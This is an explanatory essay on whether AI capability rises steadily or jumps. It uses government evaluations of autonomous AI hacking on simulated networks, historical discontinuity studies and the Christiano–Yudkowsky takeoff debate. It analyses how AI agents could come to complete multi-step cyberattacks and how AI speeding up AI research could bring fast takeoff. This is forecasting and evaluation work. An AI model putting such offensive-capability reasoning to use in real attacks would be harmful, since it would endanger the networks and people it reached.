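# Sudden jumps and steady growth in AI capability: the evidence, with cybersecurity as the main case

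## What counts as a jump in AI capability?

Researchers track AI capability by giving successive models the same tests and plotting the scores over time. They disagree about the shape of the curve. Some think capability rises steadily enough that observers could have predicted it from earlier scores. Others think it sometimes jumps, especially in specialised fields where a little more skill has large consequences. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to paying ChatGPT users in April 2026, can serve as evidence for either view.

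For someone who used ChatGPT for office work, GPT-5.5 was an ordinary upgrade. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that it scored 84.9% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, up from 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, and 84.4% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, up from 82.7%. The gains were larger in command-line work and advanced mathematics, which few chatbot users try. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* that the model ranked only seventh on a leaderboard where people vote between two chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one.

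The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, measures how long a hacking task a model can finish on its own, counted in the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above that trend. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* left open whether the two models were an "isolated break" or part of a faster trend. An earlier TIME article, *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, warned that policymakers and the public might stop paying attention to progress they could not see first-hand.

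### Two pictures of progress

The smooth picture allows for very fast progress. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), an essay from the AI safety community, describes continuous development as a path that extrapolation would roughly have predicted, on which no single project produces a system far more competent than everything before it. One reason to expect this is that a new system usually replaces another that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, found none of the arguments for a large leap near human-level AI convincing, though in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* it still treats the question as open. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level ability.)

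The other picture is based on particular fields. An average over many tests can rise slowly while one of the skills it covers improves quickly. In some fields, a skill also becomes useful late and all at once. For example, a program that gets nine-tenths of the way into a bank's network still can't steal anything. Some people who hold this picture expect the skill itself to jump, while others expect only its consequences to. Consequences can jump even if the skill improves smoothly, so two people can agree on every data point and still disagree about whether AI "jumped".

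### Five terms and an invented series

The *frontier* is the best result any AI model has achieved by a given date. The *trend* is the line or curve that fits the earlier frontier results, extended forward. Suppose a hacking test awards points, and the frontier rose by two points every six months for a year and a half. The table shows four ways this invented series could continue.

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
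|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb (score) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Jump (score) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| Change of slope (score) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Threshold effect (full attacks completed out of ten, with the scores of the steady climb) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

A *jump* is a result well above the range that the earlier trend predicted for its date. Here the score reaches 26 in month 24, when the trend predicted 18, and then rises at the same rate as before.

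A *change of slope* is a lasting change in the rate of progress rather than a single step up, so the line bends without a gap. A score of 20 in month 24 hardly stands out, but by month 36 the frontier is six points above the old trend and the difference is still growing.

A *threshold effect* is a sudden change in what a system can accomplish, caused by a gradual change in underlying skill. In the last row, the score rises two points at a time, as in the first. But a full attack needs about 19 points, so a chart of completed attacks stays almost flat for two years and then rises sharply within six months.

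These cases are hardest to tell apart just after a surprising score, when people most want to know which one they are in. In month 24, nobody can tell from a score of 26 whether the next will be 28 or 36. Under the working rule in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, one surprising point does not change the forecast, but after two in a row the researchers generally start a new, faster trend. They also consider how regular the earlier points were. If the first four scores had been 10, 17, 11 and 19, a score of 26 would not have been surprising. They use the word "robust" only for clear departures from a well-established trend.

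### How large is a jump?

AI Impacts measures a jump by the years of earlier progress that it equals:

> size in years = (observed value − value the trend predicts) ÷ earlier progress per year

The invented jump above has a size of (26 − 18) ÷ 4, or two years. AI Impacts gives a larger example. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. A new design reaches 800, which is 190 units above the trend, or 95 years of progress at the old pace. The group records anything above ten years as a moderate discontinuity and anything above a hundred as a large one.

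Measuring a jump from the predicted value rather than the last observed one matters when a field has stood still. If nothing improves for a century and one invention then delivers exactly the progress people had expected over that century, the size of the jump is zero, because the field has only caught up with the prediction.

For the many measures of AI that grow exponentially, the same calculation uses logarithms. A model leads the trend by log₂(observed ÷ predicted) doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the lead in months or years.

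Whether a new model counts as a jump depends heavily on which trend it is compared with. Suppose a model can finish hacking tasks eight times as long as the best model could eight months earlier, which is three doublings. In November 2025, AISI estimated that task length doubled every eight months. By that estimate, the model is two doublings, or sixteen months, ahead of the trend. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, which puts the same model 1.3 doublings, or about six months, ahead.

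Measuring jumps in calendar years causes a further problem when capability doubles every few months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from a research non-profit that tests AI mainly on software tasks, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. At that pace, capability would double about 28 times in ten years, so a model would have to beat the trend by a factor of roughly 250 million to qualify as even a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. The group devised its scale for measures such as ship sizes and bridge spans, where ten years brings modest progress. Applied to AI, the scale would exclude almost anything that might alarm a security agency.

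The number of doublings is a useful second unit because it doesn't depend on how fast the field is moving. A model that handles tasks four times as long as the trend predicted is two doublings ahead. That gap is less than nine months of progress at METR's pace, but four years in a field that doubles every two years.

Doublings suit quantities with a true zero, such as hours of work. They make little sense for percentage scores, or for an index whose zero point was chosen for convenience. Months are the natural unit for those measures. For example, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on an index of cyber tests. Months also matter to anyone with a deadline, since faster growth in AI capability doesn't make a software patch or a law arrive sooner.

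### Speed, discontinuity and surprise

Speed is the rate of progress, and a discontinuity is a departure from the previous rate. Progress can be fast without being discontinuous, as it was in image generation. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, then a new kind of image generator, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018, their faces were nearly photorealistic. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* recounts that each paper along the way made minor improvements to the last and used more computing power.

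AI Impacts also does not strictly count a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the making of better AI as a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. People living through a fast loop might not notice the difference, however. A large gap in power between two parties does not imply a jump either, since Western European armies conquered much of the world with rifles that had improved a little every decade.

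Surprise at a result is a reason to check the trend, but it cannot by itself establish a jump. In December 2026 AISI disclosed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, the hardest of the institute's simulated networks, in just over five hours. Staff had spent five months designing, building and securing it, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) described the institute as caught off guard. But at the pace AISI had estimated in February, the frontier doubles about every five months, so a test that is out of reach when its designers begin can be within reach when they finish, without any break in the trend.

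A jump can also be foreseeable. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Anyone following the growing range of rockets could have predicted this jump, because a ballistic missile needs more speed to fly farther.

### How evaluators measure capability

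A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In CyberGym, for example, a model gets descriptions of 1,507 past software flaws and must write code that uses each one to crash the program. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, which can happen well below 100% if some questions are faulty. Saturation can hide a jump in capability. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so GPT-5.5's small lead over GPT-5.4 (81.8% to 79.0%, by OpenAI's figures) may understate the improvement.

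A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI uses self-contained hacking tasks to estimate the length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. Its staff timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so this measure has a ceiling too.

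A *capability index* combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures general ability, and Epoch AI built a separate cyber version from about fifteen sets of tests. New, harder benchmarks can be added to an index as old ones saturate, so it can still distinguish between the strongest models.

On a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network, a model must carry out a whole attack in many steps. The attack on AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. The range represents a small company network with no defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside it.

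Every one of these measures depends on the *test budget*, the tokens, money or time that a model may use on a task. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) When security researchers at Lyptus Research raised the budget for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens per task, its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is almost 1.8 doublings. Lyptus had measured one doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget alone had the same effect as about ten months of progress, more than the seven-month lead that Epoch AI found for Mythos Preview. Comparing models with different budgets can therefore create a false jump or hide a real one. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens when it calculates time horizons,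 and accepts that this limit understates what recent models can do.

### Why cybersecurity has high leverage

"Cyber capability" covers at least two skills. *Vulnerability discovery* is finding a weakness in software, such as a line of code that lets input overflow into neighbouring memory. *Exploit development* is turning a known weakness into a working attack, in this example by finding input that corrupts the memory so that the program runs the attacker's code. A successful attack needs both skills, but they can improve at different rates. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a clear leap in exploit development but found its advance in discovery much harder to establish.

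A *high-leverage domain* is a field in which a modest gain in capability has large effects on security or society. Cybersecurity fits partly because software agents work at the speed and scale of computers. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, after its AI submitted over 1,000 of them in a few months. It also reports that seven teams in a US government contest found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. A flaw in a widely used program also exposes everyone who runs it. Defenders have to close every hole because an attacker needs only one, and in *That Mythos moment* the law firm Stephenson Harwood expects AI to worsen this old imbalance. Epoch AI argues that if models like Mythos became widely available, organisations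 would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

Defenders have this leverage too, because they can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. A high score on a simulated network also doesn't show that a model could damage a real one. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

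## How often do technologies jump, and is AI likely to?

One way to judge whether AI will jump is to count how often other technologies have. AI Impacts began doing this in 2015. It asked for suggestions, offered a bounty for good ones, and collected 38 measures of progress in about 21 areas, from the length of bridges to deaths from syphilis. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reported that ten events had each put at least one measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

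The ten are the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 degrees above absolute zero.

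The researchers extended each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and found 88 departures of more than ten years, 39 of them of more than a century. Many came from patchy data, such as a series with one entry every hundred years, and Grace judged only 14 of the 39 to be clear departures. (One event can break several records, which is how ten events account for 14 departures.)

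Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32%, had at least one of these large, clear jumps. The average rate was about 0.1% a year for each measure, or one jump every thousand years. Yet about 14% of all progress happened in these jumps, because they are so big. If a measure climbs steadily for a thousand years and also has one jump worth 150 years of progress, the jump accounts for 150 of the 1,150 years' worth of total progress, or 13%.

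These figures probably overstate how often a technology picked at random would jump, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It listed a technology when someone thought it had leapt ahead, and kept it if a quick check made that look plausible. AI Impacts therefore offers its numbers as a loose upper bound. A smaller error may make the figures too low, since the researchers followed some measures for only part of their history and could have missed jumps outside it. The yearly rate also depends heavily on how it is calculated. It fell to about 0.02% when AI Impacts pooled the years of every measure, largely because some series include thousands of years with very little data.

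Whether a technology appears to have jumped also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships, which the researchers used for comparison, had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that shoots upwards as it nears a particular date. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and the eleven jumps in tonnage that the usual method had found among the navy's own ships disappeared.

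The rate is also hard to apply to AI because it describes a single measure, and AI developers report results on dozens. If each of a hundred independent measures has a 0.1% chance a year of a century-sized jump, we should expect one such jump about every ten years.

### Records across the Atlantic

Four of the ten events broke speed records for getting something across the Atlantic, and two of those four show how gradual progress can produce a jump.

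Until 1919, the fastest way for a passenger to cross the Atlantic was by ship, and liners had been getting slowly faster for about eighty years. That year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping in a modified bomber. They took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

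The speed of aeroplanes themselves hadn't jumped. The Wright brothers' first machine had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour in 1903, and ocean liners averaged that speed by about 1909. If the plane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But early planes flew only hundreds of feet. Over the next sixteen years they gained both speed and range, but the extra speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles, so all of it counted at once.

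The intercontinental missile brought a similar jump in 1957, when the Soviet R-7 cut the time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. This jump was even harder to avoid because, by Grace's rough calculation, a ballistic missile had to reach about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest stretch of the Atlantic. The Lockheed Constellation, a record-breaking aeroplane of 1945, flew at 288 knots. Unless aircraft had become many times faster in the meantime, the first missile to make the crossing was bound to beat the record by a wide margin, however gradually rockets had improved.

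Anyone who plotted only the Atlantic record, and not how far planes and rockets could fly, would not have seen either event coming, because an aircraft or rocket could enter the record only once it could fly far enough to cross. AI tests can have a similar threshold. For example, a cyber range that counts only finished attacks does not record partial progress.

Nuclear weapons jumped for a different reason. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Chemical explosives release energy from the bonds between atoms, while fission bombs release the far greater energy inside the nucleus. Physicists had discovered fission only a few years earlier, so there was no long record of weak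 fission bombs to extrapolate from. The United States also spent heavily, about $23 billion in 2018 prices. In addition, a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material to sustain itself.

Whether even this counts as a jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts found only weak evidence on cost, and it did not clearly show that nuclear weapons were cheaper per unit of explosive power.

### What follows a jump, and where jumps occur

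AISI could not say whether the cyber results of spring 2026 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Grace concludes from past technologies that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. She counted 15 measures whose rate of progress had changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a change of slope coincided with a jump. The clearest example is the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, which had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before a ceramic caused a jump in 1987 and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterward.

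It needs checking because the count starts from changes of slope, while a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps come with a change of slope. Twenty of the 38 measures had a jump of more than ten years, so 14 of those 20 also had a change of slope that coincided with one. That is still a high share, but many of these measures jumped several times, and a measure counts among the 14 even if only one of its jumps coincided with a change of slope. After some jumps, progress stopped for decades or longer. Nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years, and by many measures it took forty years for a ship to outgrow the Great Eastern.

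How often jumps occurred depended heavily on the kind of measure. AI Impacts separated measures of overall performance from features, which are good to have but aren't a technology's main purpose. The table counts every jump of more than ten years, including those where the trend was unclear.

| Kind of measure | Example | Measures studied | Jumps per measure | Share with any jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
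| Feature of a product | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 4.6 | 81% |
| Technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| All others | Number of books produced | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

A designer can push one feature a long way by sacrificing the others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that the researchers knew of was about one mile. But the shells carried little explosive, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun, which was built to frighten Parisians, was accurate enough only to hit a city. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money until its owners sold it for laying cables. Perhaps engineers could have built such a gun or ship earlier if anyone had wanted one.

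By analogy with other technologies, jumps in AI should be more common in single skills than in overall usefulness. That fits a pattern in which a few specialised fields jump while the average rises steadily, although the comparison rests on only six measures of product performance. Even with steady average growth, a jump in a single skill could be dangerous if that skill can do serious harm.

### A second estimate

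Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the selection problem. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and read up on each one. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps (24% of the list) big, including those in aviation, printing, radar and the transistor.

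To compare this with AI Impacts' figure, Sempere assumed that a third of his big jumps would pass its stricter test. That leaves four technologies out of 50, which he rounds to a 10% chance that a technology ever makes a large, clear jump, against AI Impacts' 32%. For a technology that does jump, he puts the chance of it happening in a given year at about 1%, so the overall rate is about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts'. This match is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on his assumption that a third would pass.

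The two estimates also count different things. AI Impacts measured particular quantities, such as the speed of a message across the ocean, while Sempere judged whole technologies, mostly from their Wikipedia articles. He admits that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many, and a commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study gave some evidence that it did. The AI Impacts team had already investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies and found jumps in only three. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausible big jumps.

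For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, clear jump to 30%, with a yearly chance of about 2% if it happens at all. He says he did this by feel, partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump.

Another commenter thought the exercise was close to useless because a historian with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from can make almost anything look continuous. Coronavirus case numbers followed a smooth curve too. The commenter suggested asking whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have improved steadily for centuries, but their arrival was abrupt for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not looked for smooth curves, and that he had counted radar as a jump even though engineers had built several versions. Whether anybody could have predicted the curve in advance still matters for forecasting, but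 the commenter's question is more useful for deciding when safeguards must be ready.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Base rates allow for exceptions, and AI safety researchers have argued for years over whether AI is one. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated it on Discord in September 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a retrospective on the exchange, describes Christiano as expecting both investment and capability to build up continuously. Yudkowsky expected the most important step to be abrupt.

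Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate, the reasoning is that if you can build something impressive this year, you could probably have built something slightly less impressive last year, and that would have been useful too. So a technology that transforms the world should come after weaker versions that already changed it noticeably. From this, Christiano forecasts that the world economy, which currently doubles about every 25 years, will double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a one-year period.

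The argument also depends on investment. Sudden advances are easier on problems that few people have worked on, and Christiano expected companies to spend enormous sums on AI long before it became powerful enough to be decisive. By then, they would already have found the easy improvements. AI Impacts imagines guns that fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and supposes that a gun reaching 500 would be a hundred times more useful. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to build it. Bullet speed might jump, but the new gun would also cost far more, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. The argument is less reassuring for people who might be shot at, because they would face the faster bullet whatever the gun cost.

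A commenter on Sempere's post worked out roughly how far ahead one well-funded secret project could get. The largest AI projects at the time cost around $100 million, and the commenter reckoned that a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion. That is ten thousand times as much, or a little over 13 doublings. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) discusses an OpenAI estimate that the computing power behind the largest AI experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months. At that pace, 13 doublings take slightly under four years, so even a trillion-dollar secret project would have fallen short of AI Impacts' ten-year mark. But four years is a very long lead in AI, and the calculation covers only money, not the possibility that someone has a better idea.

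Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. No other species built spacecraft that got even part of the way to the Moon. Humans can do nuclear physics with a brain that natural selection shaped for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals. He argues that if a small change to a brain could add so much ability, a small change to an AI system might too.

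Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so scientific ability could stay near zero and then rise sharply as a side effect. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so if general reasoning helps, they will build crude versions of it early. Yudkowsky accepts this difference but thinks the example still shows that there are such leaps to find. AI Impacts also questions the example, since humans may owe much of their success to language and sharing inventions rather than to any great gain in individual intelligence.

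A related argument holds that the range of human ability is narrow. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates this with invented dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day, because the gap between those two people is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Christiano expected AI to take much longer to cross the human range on many tasks. Repeated tests of AI on human tasks can check this part of the debate most directly.

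Yudkowsky also argues that a technology can have most of its successor's ideas without getting most of its results. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% of its transactions. A forerunner may also come too late to serve as a warning. About an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. So the two men can agree that a weaker version always comes first and still disagree about whether it comes years or days earlier.

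*Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, an essay that leans towards expecting sudden progress in AI, concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely see breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier. It lists as exceptions Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Bitcoin may still support Christiano's view, since hardly anyone was investing in cryptocurrencies beforehand. Only nuclear chain reactions look much like AI in importance, and they depended on physics that was new at the time.

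Faster methods are another possible source of jumps. In November 2021 Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, as evidence against Christiano's view. A commenter on an earlier Christiano essay had described how a faster method could cause a jump. People may work on a problem for years with a method that needs far more computation as the problem grows. If someone then finds a method whose computation grows slowly, and powerful computers are already available, performance can jump suddenly. Christiano replied that he knew of no example with significant economic impact, and that his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common. The commenter agreed that they were rare where many people had worked on a problem, but thought they were more frequent on problems that few people cared about.

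The historical evidence supports Christiano's side of the argument about heavily funded technologies, but it is weaker for a narrow skill within one. A company can spend billions on general ability while hardly anyone works on a particular task, and the general gains can then suddenly improve performance on that task.

### Uneven skills, and one algorithm

AI Impacts considered eleven arguments for a jump near human-level AI, of which the one from "uneven skills" is the most relevant to specialised fields. To replace a person at a job, a machine has to be good enough at every part of it, so its weakest skill determines when it can take over. By then its other skills may be far better than a human's. For example, a self-driving car might notice cyclists much more reliably than people do years before it is safe enough overall to drive alone. Once such cars were common, cycling would quite suddenly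 become much safer.

AI Impacts makes two objections. First, if this argument were right, large jumps should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, but such replacements are common and large jumps are rare. Second, people can use a machine's strong skills early by supplying the weak ones themselves, as drivers already do when they let a computer choose the route. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill. For example, a human driver can't use a computer's quick reactions if the computer can't drive safely.

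The objection that jumps are rare is weaker now than when AI Impacts made it. At the time, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, and it said it would reconsider if it turned out to have missed a pattern of this type. The transatlantic flight looks like such a pattern. Planes were fast long before they could fly far, and ships could not make use of that speed. Hacking fits the pattern only in part. Some of the benefit comes early, because a human expert can take a flaw that an AI has found and write the attack by hand, but the speed and scale of a fully automatic attack come only when the AI can manage every step.

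According to the "one algorithm" argument, if intelligence rests on a simple idea, researchers might find it in one enormous step. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, which some people take as a sign that the idea is simple. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps. The argument works only if intelligence is simple in some way that those inventions weren't.

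Researchers may also have found the algorithm already. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, is the obvious candidate. The remaining work would then mostly be adding computing power and making adjustments, and AI Impacts notes that people would normally expect this to bring continuous progress. The jump would have happened when the method began to work. This possibility leaves less room for a sudden leap in general ability, but it gives little indication of when rising general ability becomes enough for any particular task.

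### When AI speeds up AI research

AI could also speed up progress by doing some of the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how this might build up gradually. An early coding assistant speeds up research a little. A later system might help choose the settings for training new models and speed research up more. Eventually AI does most of the research, and each stage shortens the next.

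Christiano gave a version with numbers. Suppose AI doubles the speed of AI research as a whole. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If the times kept halving, any number of doublings would fit inside a year. Something would presumably slow this down, such as the time experiments take or the supply of chips.

Yudkowsky thinks a small change in the strength of this feedback can have a large effect, and compares it to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, almost none are left after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Similarly, if each improvement in AI led on average to slightly fewer than one further improvement, progress would depend on human researchers, but a small gain could raise the average above one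 and make progress self-sustaining.

The comparison holds only if improvements lead to further improvements in this way without outside help. In practice, human researchers keep adding ideas, so AI's contribution starts small and grows, and overall progress accelerates before AI could sustain it alone. AI Impacts argues more broadly that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate the world. It would take the argument much more seriously if measurements showed an unusually strong loop, and companies can now measure how much of their research AI does. Christiano did allow that built-up gains could arrive very quickly if people refused to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then changed their minds.

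So the feedback argument mainly supports a change in the rate of AI progress. It gives no special reason to expect a single jump in cybersecurity capability, though with faster general progress, AI would reach every later threshold sooner.

### AI's record before 2025

The AI Impacts study included two measures of AI, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its trend. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 rating four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, made far fewer errors than earlier entrants, and Grace puts it a few years ahead of trend. But that trend consisted of only the two previous contests, which is too little data to predict the next result with confidence. As Grace acknowledges, two measures are also too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than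 other technologies.

Go is harder to settle. Yudkowsky considers AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, a clear break in the trend of Go programs, even though it contained few new ideas. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the break. Small teams or single programmers had written the earlier programs, while DeepMind put far more people and computing power into the problem. Christiano expected that playing strength plotted against research spending would look much smoother than playing strength plotted against time, although he said he didn't know the history in detail. Neither of them put a number on the gap. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, belonged to a series of record experiments whose computing power had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, according to the estimate Carey discusses. Forecasters can anticipate a jump in spending more easily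 than a jump in ideas, but only if someone tracks the spending.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest earlier language model, released only months before, had 17 billion. Commenters on Sempere's post argued that GPT-3 was nevertheless an almost textbook case of continuous progress, because its error in predicting text fell about as far as expected from the trend in earlier, smaller models. One of them added that a model could stay on trend at predicting text and still jump in another ability, such as writing code.

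AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, divides opinion in a similar way. The first version surprised specialists, and Yudkowsky says the second still did far better than they expected. His evidence is their surprise, and he doesn't measure how far the result departed from an earlier trend. He adds that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first version, was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of working out a protein's shape.

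## How can steady improvement produce sudden success?

AlphaFold 2 could start replacing other methods once it was accurate enough, and it would have reached that point even if its accuracy had risen slowly. Steady improvement can turn into sudden success in several ways. Some change what people can do with AI, while others only change how its progress looks on a chart.

### Chains of steps

Many tasks succeed only if every step does. Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, however the other steps went. Its chance of completing the task is

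> chance of success = pⁿ

An attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps. For a task of that length, the formula gives:

| Success at each step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at all 32 steps | 0.08% | 3% | 19% | 52% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step of a long attack from 80% to 90% halves the number of mistakes but barely changes the share of attacks completed. Raising it from 95% to 98% increases the chance of completing the whole attack from one in five to slightly better than even.

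In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model can finish with a chosen probability s:

> longest task, in steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, the task can be about 138 steps long. Once mistakes are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can finish. A model can therefore seem to have nearly stopped improving on short questions, where it gains only half a percentage point, while the length of task it can finish doubles.

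Sinha and colleagues measured this with a deliberately simple task, in which a model looks up the numbers that a list assigns to common words and adds them. With at least 80% accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one go and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If every addition was equally reliable, these results correspond to success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 add about five times as many numbers.

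However, the change need not be instant. To rise from 3% to 72% on the 32-step task, a model must make about a tenth as many mistakes, which takes 3.4 halvings. If mistakes halve each time METR's time horizon doubles, and it doubles every 131 days, the rise takes about 15 months. Several models would probably come out in that time, with success rates in between.

One very hard step can make the change sharper. A model that gets each of the first 31 steps right 99% of the time but always fails the last one has a success rate of zero. If its successor gets that last step right 90% of the time, the success rate rises to 66%.

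Either way, the jump is real for anyone who needs the whole task completed. It is less certain how closely real attacks follow the formula, which assumes that steps are independent and that any mistake makes the attack fail.

### Retries, recovery and linked mistakes

An *agent*, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, can often retry a failed step. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the chance of success at a step as 1 − (1 − p)^r, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and r is the number of independent attempts allowed. Allowing a second attempt raises the chance of success at a 90% step to 99%, and the chance of completing the 32-step attack from 3% to 72%, with the same model. If the agent could repeat each step until it worked, it would always finish, and would need about 36 attempts on average, compared with 32 if every step worked the first time.

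Retrying works only if the agent notices that a step has failed. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) distinguishes attempts that a system rejects from wrong results that it accepts. More retries help with rejected attempts, but only better work or better checking helps with wrong results that the system accepts.

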